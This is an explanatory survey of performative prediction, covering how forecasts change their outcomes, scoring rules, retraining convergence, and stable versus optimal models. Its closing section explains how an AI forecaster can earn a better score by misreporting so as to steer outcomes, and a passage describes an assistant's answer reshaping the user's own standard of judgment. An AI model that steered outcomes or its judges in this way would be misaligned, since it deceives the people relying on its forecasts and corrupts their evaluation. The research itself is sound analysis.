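# Reward and evaluation criteria that depend on a model's own downstream effects

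## Scoring a forecast that can change its outcome

In performative prediction, publishing or using a forecast changes the outcomes or data that the forecast concerns. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have studied it, and much of their work concerns how to evaluate such forecasts. People normally judge a forecast by comparing it with the outcome. If the forecast helped cause or prevent that outcome, the comparison no longer measures only how well the forecaster understood the world.

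*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example. Drivers are leaving a concert after an accident has partly blocked the main road, and a car navigation service predicts that a smaller country road will be faster. Many drivers see the prediction and take the country road, which becomes so congested that it is no longer the fastest route. The prediction fitted the traffic before anyone saw it but not the traffic it produced, even though nobody was trying to game the service. Anyone who scores the service on that evening's travel times is scoring it on an outcome it helped to cause.

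### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the forecast and the outcome. In the standard account, the person or body requesting the forecast, called the principal, announces the formula in advance. The forecaster then reports a probability p that an event will happen. The event happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and the principal pays S(p, y). The principal wants a formula under which the forecaster earns the most, on average, by reporting the probability he or she actually believes.

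Some reasonable-looking formulas give the forecaster a reason to misreport. Suppose the forecaster reports a probability p, and the principal pays p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. A forecaster who believes the event has a 70% chance expects 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This increases with p, so the forecaster maximizes the expected payment by reporting 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the highest expected score when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. It is strictly proper if only an honest forecast does. The two best-known examples are the Brier score, −(p − y)², and the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logarithmic score with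 its sign reversed is also the loss developers use to train large language models.

The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward honesty when the report cannot affect the outcome. If an event has a true probability of 0.7 whatever anyone reports, an honest report has an expected Brier score of −(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21. An underconfident report of 0.5 and an overconfident report of 0.9 both have an expected score of −0.25. Under the logarithmic score, the expected scores are −0.611 for the honest report, −0.693 for 0.5 and −0.765 for 0.9.

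Both calculations hold the 0.7 constant while the report varies. Most work on scoring rules takes this for granted, but McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The assumption is safe for a language model that learns to predict the next word of an existing document, because the document was there before the prediction, but it is false for the navigation service, whose forecast can change the outcome.

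### The response function

When a forecast can change its outcome, the probability of the event is a function of the forecast rather than a constant. Let the response function f(p) be the true probability of the event once the forecaster has released the forecast p. Ordinary forecasting is the special case in which f is constant. A forecast p is correct, with its own effect counted, when f(p) = p, meaning that p is a fixed point of f.

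Suppose the navigation service reports a probability p that the country road will jam, and drivers' responses make the actual probability f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p (the numbers are invented). If the service reports 0, many drivers take the road and it jams with probability 0.9. If the service then reports 0.9 the next evening, enough drivers stay away to lower the probability to 0.45, so the report is wrong again. The only correct report is 0.6, because drivers' responses to it make the actual probability 0.6.

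The traffic forecast is self-defeating because releasing it pushes the outcome away from what it predicted. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes another standard example from the philosophical literature of the 1960s. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and put their land to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

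A self-fulfilling forecast moves the outcome closer to what was predicted. The usual illustration is a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) traces the difference between self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts to the people who respond. He calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam would, and "trackers" if they do the same, as frightened depositors do.

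Oesterheld and colleagues, whose paper considers AI systems that only make forecasts, use a bank run as an example. A newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers consider it when deciding whether to withdraw their savings. The response function f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) gives the resulting probability of a run. It has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. A forecast of 0.1 leaves the bank fairly safe, but a forecast of 0.9 very probably ruins it.

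Harel argues that self-fulfilling responses raise no special problem for prediction, since they can only help a prediction come true. That is right if the aim is only to be correct, but it does not protect the bank. When several forecasts would be correct, the forecaster's choice among them determines what happens, and accuracy is no basis for choosing.

### When a correct forecast exists

For a long time, people expected that a correct forecast would not always exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. Two papers answered him in 1954 using a theorem from topology. Herbert Simon considered the effect of polls on elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani treated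 the problem more generally in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

When the forecast is a single probability p and f is continuous, the intermediate value theorem is enough to prove that f(p) = p for some p. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0, where it equals f(0), and at most zero at p = 1, where it equals f(1) − 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, on which the 1954 papers relied, extends the result to forecasts over many outcomes.

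The argument doesn't limit the number of fixed points, and the bank run has more than one. There is exactly one if changing the forecast always changes the true probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that amount. Two different fixed points would violate this condition, because the true probabilities at those points would differ by exactly as much as the forecasts. The traffic example has a slope of −0.5, so it has only one correct forecast.

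If f is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2, and many infections follow if and only if they do not impose it. Then f(p) = 1 for p up to 1/2 and f(p) = 0 above. A forecast of 1/2 or lower makes the outbreak certain and any higher forecast prevents it, so no published forecast can be correct.

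No forecast is correct here because the curve jumps downward, from above the 45-degree line to below it, without touching it. An upward jump, such as a panic that breaks out suddenly once the forecast of a bank run passes some threshold, still leaves at least one correct forecast.

Researchers disagree about how often continuity fails in practice. Grunberg and Modigliani thought their conditions normally hold. Harel gives several reasons to doubt this. Vote shares move in steps, so a candidate in a town with ten voters can receive only eleven different shares. Newspapers round the figures they print, and readers round them further. Shoppers treat $39.99 and $40 as quite different prices. Harel also cites a critic, Henshel, who suggested that the theorem might be logically sound but apply to nothing.

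Some of these objections are weaker for forecasts of a probability than for forecasts of a quantity. Votes come in whole numbers, but a candidate's chance of winning can change continuously with the forecast. Thresholds for action are a more serious problem because institutions create them on purpose. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and intervene where the chance is low. Suppose a district helps every pupil whose forecast is 0.7 or less, and that pupils graduate with probability 0.9 if they get help and 0.6 if they do not. Any forecast of 0.7 or less then makes the pupil's true chance 0.9, and any higher forecast makes it 0.6, so again no correct forecast exists, even though the policy is sensible.

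Palacio-Vera stresses that even where a fixed point exists, the forecaster can find it only by knowing how people form their expectations, including how far they will believe the forecast itself. If only half of the drivers in the traffic example paid attention, the response function might be 0.9 − 0.25p, and the correct forecast would be 0.72 instead of 0.6. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

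Harel adds that people's inventiveness can also make their response to a forecast unpredictable. If astronomers announce that an asteroid will strike the Earth in 100 days, an engineer may invent a way to deflect it that nobody could have foreseen. In such a case, there is no response function to write down beforehand. He concedes that this problem is a general one, since inventions are unpredictable whether or not a forecast prompts them.

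Perdomo instead lets the forecaster randomise. His method first runs a learning algorithm that repeatedly publishes forecasts, observes what follows and adjusts. It then picks at random among the predictors that the algorithm used. The result is close to calibrated, meaning that when it forecasts a given probability, the event happens about that often. This holds however discontinuously outcomes respond to the forecast, provided that they stay within a bounded range.

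The pandemic example illustrates how this is possible. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 0.49 or 0.51. The outbreak follows every forecast of 0.49 and no forecast of 0.51, so it happens half the time, which matches the average forecast. An observer who groups all forecasts near 0.5 will find them calibrated, but checking 0.49 and 0.51 separately would show that both are badly wrong. Perdomo warns against being content with calibration. He proves that forecasts can pass a very wide range of calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the largest expected loss of any predictor in the comparison.

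### Divergence and entropy

That a correct forecast can still score badly is easiest to see from the arithmetic of the Brier score. It is convenient to reverse the sign and speak of a loss, (p − y)², which the forecaster wants to keep small. After the forecast p the event happens with probability f(p), so the expected loss is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p².

Adding and subtracting f(p)² turns this into

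(f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The term (f(p) − p)² is the divergence, which measures how far the forecast lies from the true probability. The term f(p)(1 − f(p)) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is even to someone who knows the true probability. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event is as likely as not, and it vanishes when the outcome is certain. (In information theory the word usually refers to the corresponding quantity for the logarithmic score, whose expected loss splits in the same way.)

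When f is constant, the forecaster can't change the entropy, so it can lower the expected loss only by lowering the divergence. This is why the Brier score is proper. In the example with the fixed probability of 0.7, the entropy was 0.21 for every report, and misjudging the probability by 0.2 added 0.2² = 0.04. When f varies with p, both terms depend on the report. In the traffic example, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, they take the following values.

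| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Divergence | Entropy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.8100 | 0.0900 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.2025 | 0.1875 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.2475 | 0.45 |

The correct forecast of 0.6 does well here because its divergence is zero. Its remaining loss of 0.24 is all entropy, because the outcome is still quite uncertain. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are equally correct, so their expected losses differ only in entropy. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, close to the worst possible with that response function, while forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.09. Either of them therefore gets a better Brier score than 0.6, and the two score equally even though the bank will probably survive under one and probably fail under the other.

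Under the pandemic rule, by contrast, the outcome is certain after any forecast, so the entropy is always zero and the whole loss is divergence. The lowest expected loss is 0.25, which the forecaster gets by publishing exactly 1/2, and the outbreak is then certain to occur.

A forecaster who can lower the entropy of the outcome can improve the score without knowing more. The forecaster may accept some divergence between the forecast and the true probabilities in exchange for lower entropy, and so has a reason to misreport.

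### Other things an output can change

The response function describes how an output affects the outcome. An output can also change the data used to train a later model, or the standard a person uses to judge the output. One system can have more than one of these effects, and it helps to treat them separately because they enter the score at different points.

Kehrenberg and colleagues' example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default contains two such effects. If the model assigns a customer a high risk, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. f(p) describes this kind of effect on the outcome. Customers may also learn that the model exists and change their payment patterns to look safer. The bank's records then no longer show the old relation between payment patterns and default, and the bank will train its next model on those records. To describe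 this, researchers replace f with a distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

A model can affect later training data even when no single forecast changes its own outcome. For example, a language model that predicts the next word of a finished document cannot change that document, but people may publish text the model has written, and developers may train a later model on it.

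An output can change the judge without changing the outcome or the data. Suppose a user who wants the higher salary asks an assistant for help choosing between two jobs. The answer dwells on free time, and by the end the user cares more about free time than money. The user then rates the answer by a standard that the answer helped to form. In the notation above, the scoring rule S now depends on the output, so different answers are scored under different rules even if the outcome is fixed. Properness offers no protection here because its definition compares reports under the same rule.

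Rewards in reinforcement learning can have the same structure. In this kind of training, a system receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned high rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performative prediction is formally a special case of the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Deploying a model is the action, the world's response is the transition to a new state, and the loss serves as the reward. They consider the basic version closer to a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, because it has no memory and the world responds to each model as if it were the first. However, the bank can inspect all the data that its model produced, not just a payoff.

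Whether the reward has this structure depends on when the developers compute it. If they score an assistant's advice by what happened after a user followed it, the reward depends on the advice both directly and through its effects, just as the Brier score of the traffic forecast does. If an evaluator grades the advice before anyone follows it, the grade cannot reflect those later effects, though the advice may still have persuaded the evaluator.

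## Retraining on the data a model has changed

A bank that retrains its loan-default model every year trains it on customers who have already reacted to last year's model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, note that such reactions often appear in machine learning as distribution shift, where new data no longer resemble the training data. The usual remedy is to retrain. But if the model caused the shift, the retrained model will cause another, and it isn't obvious that the process will settle, or that it will settle on a good model. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt posed the problem in this form in a 2020 paper, also titled *Performative Prediction*, which gave the field its name.

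### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. If D is the distribution map, the performative risk of θ is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because the model helps to produce the data and then makes predictions about them. The decoupled risk separates these two roles:

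DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The decoupled risk is the loss of a model θ′ on data that results from deploying another model θ. Once developers have deployed θ and collected this data, they can estimate the decoupled risk of any θ′ without deploying anything else. They can't estimate the performative risk of θ′ this way, because it depends on data that would appear only after they deployed θ′.

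A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check. Developers can confirm that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

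A stable forecast can still be wrong. Suppose a school can publish only one forecast for all its pupils. Whatever it publishes, half of them will pass an exam with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. Under the Brier loss, the forecast 0.7 is stable because no other single number has a lower expected loss, but it is wrong for every pupil. Stable forecasts coincide with the fixed points of f only when the model can give each case its own probability and the scoring rule is strictly proper.

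The distribution map also covers cases in which a model determines which data exist. A lender must grant an applicant a loan to learn whether they repay it. As Fybish and Susnjak note in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the lender's later training data may therefore contain only applicants whom an earlier model approved.

### Retraining step by step

In repeated retraining, developers deploy a model θ₀, collect data from D(θ₀) and find the model θ₁ with the lowest loss on those data. They then deploy θ₁, which changes the data again, and repeat the process. A model is stable if this process leaves it unchanged.

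Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, suggest that predicting a poor exam result may discourage a student from studying. Suppose that a school announces each year the probability p that a typical pupil will pass, and that the true probability is f(p) = 0.3p + 0.49 (the numbers are invented). The school scores its forecast with the Brier loss. The model here is just the number p. On data with a given pass rate, the forecast with the lowest Brier loss is the pass rate itself, so retraining replaces each forecast with the pass rate that followed it. A first forecast of 0.2 leads to this sequence:

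| Year | Forecast p | Loss on the previous year's data | True pass rate f(p) | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | – | 0.55 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 0.237 |
| 3 | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.6865 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.6865 | 0.215 | 0.696 | 0.212 |
| Limit | 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.7 | 0.210 |

Each year the distance to 0.7 falls to 0.3 times its previous value, from 0.5 to 0.15, 0.045 and 0.0135. At 0.7 the forecast is correct and retraining no longer changes it.

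But 0.7 is not the forecast with the lowest loss. The performative risk is

PR(p) = p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p) = 0.4p² − 0.68p + 0.49,

which is lowest at p = 0.68/0.8 = 0.85. A forecast of 0.85 raises the pass rate to 0.745. The forecast is then too high by 0.105, which adds a divergence of 0.011, but the entropy falls from 0.21 to 0.19. The total is 0.201, compared with 0.21 for the stable forecast.

Retraining would move the school away from this optimum even if it started there. After a forecast of 0.85, the pass rate is 0.745. Based on those data, the school would change its forecast to 0.745, expecting its loss to fall from 0.201 to 0.19. But announcing the new forecast would lower the pass rate to 0.7135, and the loss would instead rise to 0.205. Further rounds of retraining would bring the forecast down to 0.7.

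### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their condition uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein-1 distance).
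- The smoothness β limits how strongly the data affect training. If a data point moves by some amount, the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, changes by at most β times that amount.
- The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less a given change in the gradient can move the minimum.

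Suppose two models are a distance δ apart. Their data are at most εδ apart, so the gradients computed on those data differ by at most βεδ. Retraining therefore produces models that are at most (βε/γ)δ apart. If ε is less than γ/β, each round brings any two models closer together, and the sequence converges to a single stable model. In the school example, ε is 0.3, the slope of f. The Brier loss has β = 2 and γ = 2, so βε/γ is 0.3, the factor by which the distance to 0.7 shrank each year.

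If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In Boeken and colleagues' pandemic example, where policy makers impose distancing once the forecast exceeds 1/2, retraining from a forecast of 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, describe a cycle that occurs because the loss isn't strongly convex. Their model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, and its loss on a data point z is zθ. Deploying θ = 1 makes the average of z positive, so the best model for the new data is θ = −1. Deploying that makes the average negative, so the best model is θ = 1 again. Here γ is zero, so the condition for convergence can't hold if the data respond to the model at all.

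Retraining can also converge when the condition fails, but it may then have several possible endpoints. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, the slope of the response function exceeds 1 around a forecast of 0.6. The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all meet the formal definition of stability, but retraining moves away from 0.6 after the slightest error. If the newspaper starts from 0.55, retraining lowers the forecast to 0.538 and eventually to 0.1. If it starts from 0.65, the forecast rises to 0.66 and eventually to 0.9. The first forecast can therefore determine whether the bank ends up fairly safe or very likely to fail.

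Strong convexity is a serious restriction because the losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which lets it prove convergence without requiring the loss to be convex in the parameters. This assumption is also more realistic for many uses, since a bank's customers, for example, see its decisions but not its model's parameters.

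Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation of credit scoring that many later papers have reused. A bank fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of an applicant's features into a probability of default. Applicants then alter some of their features to look safer, which doesn't change their true likelihood of default, and they incur a penalty that grows with the square of the change. An applicant's best response is to shift each alterable feature in proportion to its weight in the bank's model, and ε sets the size of the shift. The bank retrains on the altered features, and the applicants respond to the new weights. Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. The simulation starts from real credit records, but the researchers invented the applicants' response, so it illustrates the theory without testing how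 real borrowers behave.

### How far a stable model can be from the optimum

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves. In the school example, the losses on a pass and a fail differ by at most 1, so L is 1 and the bound is 0.3. The actual distance, between 0.7 and 0.85, is 0.15. When the data respond weakly to the model, retraining is a reasonable way to get close to the optimum.

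Miller and colleagues showed that the bound can be useless when the response is stronger, and that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk of all. A small change to the school example shows both problems. Suppose encouragement matters more, so that f(p) = 0.8p + 0.1. The slope is still less than 1, so retraining converges, and the only stable forecast is 0.5. But the performative risk is now −0.6p² + 0.6p + 0.1, which is highest at 0.5, where it is 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have a loss of 0.1. If a school began with a forecast of 0, retraining would move the forecast towards 0.5 and the loss would rise every year. The bound allows a distance of 0.8 between the stable forecast and the best one, but no forecast is more than 0.5 from the stable one, so the bound doesn't rule out any forecast.

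Miller and colleagues show that the performative risk is convex if the strength of response is below a threshold of γ/(2β) and a condition called mixture dominance holds. The threshold is half the strength at which retraining may stop converging. A convex risk has a bowl-shaped graph, so a method that keeps moving downhill will reach the optimum. Mixture dominance concerns the data from a model that lies between two others. Any fixed model's loss on those data must be no higher than its loss on a corresponding mixture of the data from the other two. This is always true when a probability depends linearly on the forecast. For the school, the threshold is a slope of 0.5, so the first version, at 0.3, is below it and the second, at 0.8, is above it.

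For some kinds of response, the performative risk is convex however strong the effect. Miller and colleagues give the example of forecasting an election margin, where a large predicted margin may dissuade people from voting. The risk in this example is convex if the loss is the squared error and the model shifts the margin by an amount that is linear in its parameters.

### Methods that look for the optimum

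Retraining misses the optimum because it treats the current data as fixed. When the school raises its forecast p slightly, the loss changes at a rate of 2(p − f(p)) because the forecast moves relative to the existing pass rate f(p), and at a rate of 0.3(1 − 2p) because the pass rate itself moves. Retraining accounts only for the first effect. At p = 0.7 the first effect is zero but the second is −0.12, so a higher forecast would lower the loss. At p = 0.85 the two rates are 0.21 and −0.21, and they cancel.

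Izzo and colleagues developed performative gradient descent, which uses earlier deployments to estimate the effect through the data. Suppose the school has announced forecasts of 0.2 and 0.55 and observed pass rates of 0.55 and 0.655. The pass rate rose by 0.105 when the forecast rose by 0.35, so the estimated slope is 0.3. The school can now compute both rates and adjust its forecast until they cancel. To use the method, developers must know the type of distribution the data follow, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model. They also need at least as many earlier deployments as the model has parameters, which is feasible for a scorecard with ten weights but not for a large neural network.

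In Miller and colleagues' two-stage method, developers first deploy a series of randomly chosen models and use linear regression to estimate how the parameters shift the data. They then use this estimate to search for the best model without further deployments. If the shift is linear, the number of samples needed to get within Δ of the lowest possible risk grows roughly in proportion to d/Δ, where d is the number of parameters.

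Developers can also use derivative-free methods, which do not model the response. They deploy slightly altered versions of the current model and adjust it in the direction that lowered the loss. A school that forecast 0.65 one year and 0.75 another would have expected losses of 0.217 and 0.205, so it would raise its forecast. These methods require few assumptions, but the number of samples they need grows roughly with d²/Δ².

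Miller and colleagues compared these methods with two forms of retraining in the credit simulation. Both forms come from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues. That paper distinguishes updating a model's parameters from deploying the updated model, because only deployment changes the data. One form deploys the model after every small update and the other after many. With a very weak response (ε = 0.0001), the two-stage and derivative-free methods both reached higher accuracy than either form of retraining. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, whereas the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. With a very strong response (ε = 100), the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining made little progress after 10,000 samples, and the derivative-free method never achieved useful accuracy.

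The comparison favours the two-stage method because applicants in this simulation shift their features linearly, exactly as the method assumes. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish between the error caused by too few samples and the error caused by assuming the wrong form of response. More data won't remove the second kind. Someone who fitted a straight line to the bank-run curve at the forecasts 0.1 and 0.6 would get f(p) = p and conclude that every forecast is correct. One remedy in their survey, proposed by Xue and Sun, is to choose the model with the best worst-case performance over a range of possible responses around the estimated one.

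Data collected under a single model may not show how people respond to its predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deployment as a causal intervention and studies cases where a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns. If a school district has used only one model, all pupils with the same record have received the same forecast, so the district can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of the forecast. Randomly altering some forecasts would separate them, but some pupils would then receive forecasts that the district believed to be wrong.

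People may also take time to respond to a model, and Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) adapt their method to this case in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*. A model that is optimal in the long run can do badly in the meantime. Suppose the school's pass rate is 0.55 and moves only halfway each year towards the rate its forecast would eventually produce. A forecast of 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.269 in the first year, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.7, and does not have the lower loss until the fourth year.

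Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map. To collect one, researchers would have to deploy many models on real people, including bad models, and perhaps wait years to see the effects of each. The data would still cover only the models they tried. Most experiments with these algorithms therefore use responses that the researchers wrote themselves.

### Learning from a population while changing it

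Most of the theory assumes that developers can observe the whole population. In practice they often train on a sample, which may respond to the model differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that tests a new routing model on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the sample's response makes the model's predictions come true but the population's response makes them false, so the model looks accurate in the trial and fails after release.

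Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on this error, assuming little more about people's responses than that they are continuous. For the routing company, the limit depends on the number of drivers in the sample and the share who changed their route because of a prediction, both of which the company can observe.

Rodemann and colleagues also apply their results to German job centres, using administrative records from 1975 to 2017. A job centre predicts which people are at high risk of long-term unemployment and gives them priority for training, which improves their chances of finding work. If the centres in Bavaria train a model on people who have already been through this process, the employment agency needs to know how well the model will work in the rest of Germany, where people will also respond to it. The results give an upper limit on the gap between the model's error in the sample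 and its error in the population, and this limit rises as the centres assign more people to training. They call this a fundamental trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. The trade-off concerns what the agency can guarantee, since a higher limit does not mean that the actual error is larger. They also show that retraining on the altered sample can sometimes improve the guarantee.

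Miller and colleagues' two-stage method is consistent with this, even though it learns by deliberately changing the data. It learns how people respond to different models, so varied deployments help it. Rodemann and colleagues ask whether a model's performance on one group will carry over to another, which is harder to guarantee when either group responds strongly.

### Which target is desirable

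Izzo and colleagues argue that the main purpose of training is to achieve a low loss once the model is deployed, so developers should aim for the optimum. Miller and colleagues take the same view and compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people are reassured by hearing their own ideas but don't learn whether those ideas make sense elsewhere. On this view, a stable model is useful only when it is close to optimal.

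The main objection is that a model can lower its performative risk by making people more predictable. This happens in an example that Miller and colleagues use to make a technical point about convexity. Suppose outcomes average 10 whatever the forecast, and their standard deviation equals the forecast. The stable forecast is 10, which is correct on average and has an expected squared error of 100. The optimal forecast is 5. It is too low by 5, but it reduces the standard deviation to 5, so the expected squared error is 25 + 25 = 50. In another of their examples, every model is stable, and the optimal one makes the outcome zero for everybody. A platform with enough influence over its users (what researchers call performative power) could likewise improve its score by narrowing the range of things they do.

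Whether this is harmful depends on whether the outcome is good or bad, which the performative risk doesn't measure. In the school example, the optimal forecast raised the pass rate from 70% to 74.5%. If the same response function described a lender's borrowers, who default more often when a high predicted risk raises their interest rate, the optimal forecast would still be 0.85 and the lender's loss would equal the school's, but the forecast would raise the default rate from 70% to 74.5%.

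Stability doesn't protect people from bad outcomes either. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction. Retraining on such records would preserve the error. They contrast this with models that predict readmission, where a high predicted risk leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. If the hospital retrained on those records without accounting for the care, the new model could rate the same patients as low-risk, and they could lose the care that was helping them.

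Developers could instead add the outcome to the objective. Miller and colleagues suggest penalizing undesirable data, such as a high average default rate, but show that the penalty has no effect on standard retraining. At each round of retraining the data are already fixed, so the penalty is the same for every candidate model and can't affect which one is chosen. If the lender adds a penalty of 1 for each default, retraining still leads to a forecast of 0.7 and a default rate of 70%. A method that accounts for the forecast's effect on defaults would produce a forecast of 0.475, which lowers the default rate to about 63% but understates the risk by about 0.16.

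Both targets also compare models only with one another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework omits the case in which nobody deploys a model, so it can't express the effect of introducing one. A hospital could find the best of its mortality models and still not know whether patients would be better off without any.

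Fybish and Susnjak report a related dispute about the aims of modelling. Khosrowi distinguishes an "appraisal" view, on which performative effects can be valuable, from a "mitigation" view, on which modellers should predict people's responses and adjust the model to counteract them. He finds neither satisfactory. Modellers who choose predictions partly for their effects may let their values shape the model in ways that undermine its credibility, but those who only try to cancel the effects may lose benefits such as the follow-up care that prevents a readmission.

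*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for an equilibrium. It argues that performativity is a basic condition of all applied machine learning, and that institutions should respond with continuous engagement. This would give people a way to object to a stable but harmful model, which neither target provides. However, institutions would still have to decide when to retrain and on which data, and to decide well they would need to know how people respond to the model.

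## Why accuracy scores can reward dishonest forecasts

A forecaster who knows how people will respond to a forecast can use that knowledge to predict correctly or to steer the outcome toward one that suits the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues study which of these uses a proper scoring rule rewards. In their model, an expert, either a person or an AI system, knows the response function f, which maps each forecast to the probabilities that result from it, and reports the forecast with the highest expected score. The principal doesn't know f and controls only the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the expert believes will happen after the forecast is published, so the honest forecasts are the fixed points of f.

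They find that an honest forecast almost never has the highest expected score. The gap between the highest-scoring forecast and an honest one depends on the scoring rule and on how strongly people respond to the forecast.

### The forecaster's stake in the outcome

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecast p when the event has probability q. Gneiting and Raftery showed in 2007 that every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has the form

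S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a convex function and g is its slope. Setting q = p shows that G(p) is the expected score of a correct forecast. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that is the entropy with its sign reversed.

Geometrically, the expected score is the height of a line at the true probability q, where the line is the tangent to the curve G at the forecast p. Because G is convex, the tangent never rises above the curve, so if q is fixed, the forecaster does best to report p = q, where the tangent touches the curve. The divergence is the gap between the curve and the tangent at q.

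The slope g(p) equals S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the forecaster's score if the event happens minus their score if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.7 gets −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, so g(0.7) is 0.4. In effect, the forecaster has bet on the event. This bet is harmless unless the forecaster can affect the result, as they can with a performative forecast.

When the true probability is f(p), the expected score is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). As p rises, this changes at the rate

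g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term is the gain from bringing the forecast closer to the true probability. The second is the forecaster's stake multiplied by the rate at which the forecast moves that probability. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms must cancel, which gives

f(p) − p = −g(p)f′(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if the stake is zero or the outcome doesn't respond to small changes in the forecast. Otherwise the forecaster gives up some correctness to make the outcome more favourable to the bet. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, this means making the outcome more predictable.

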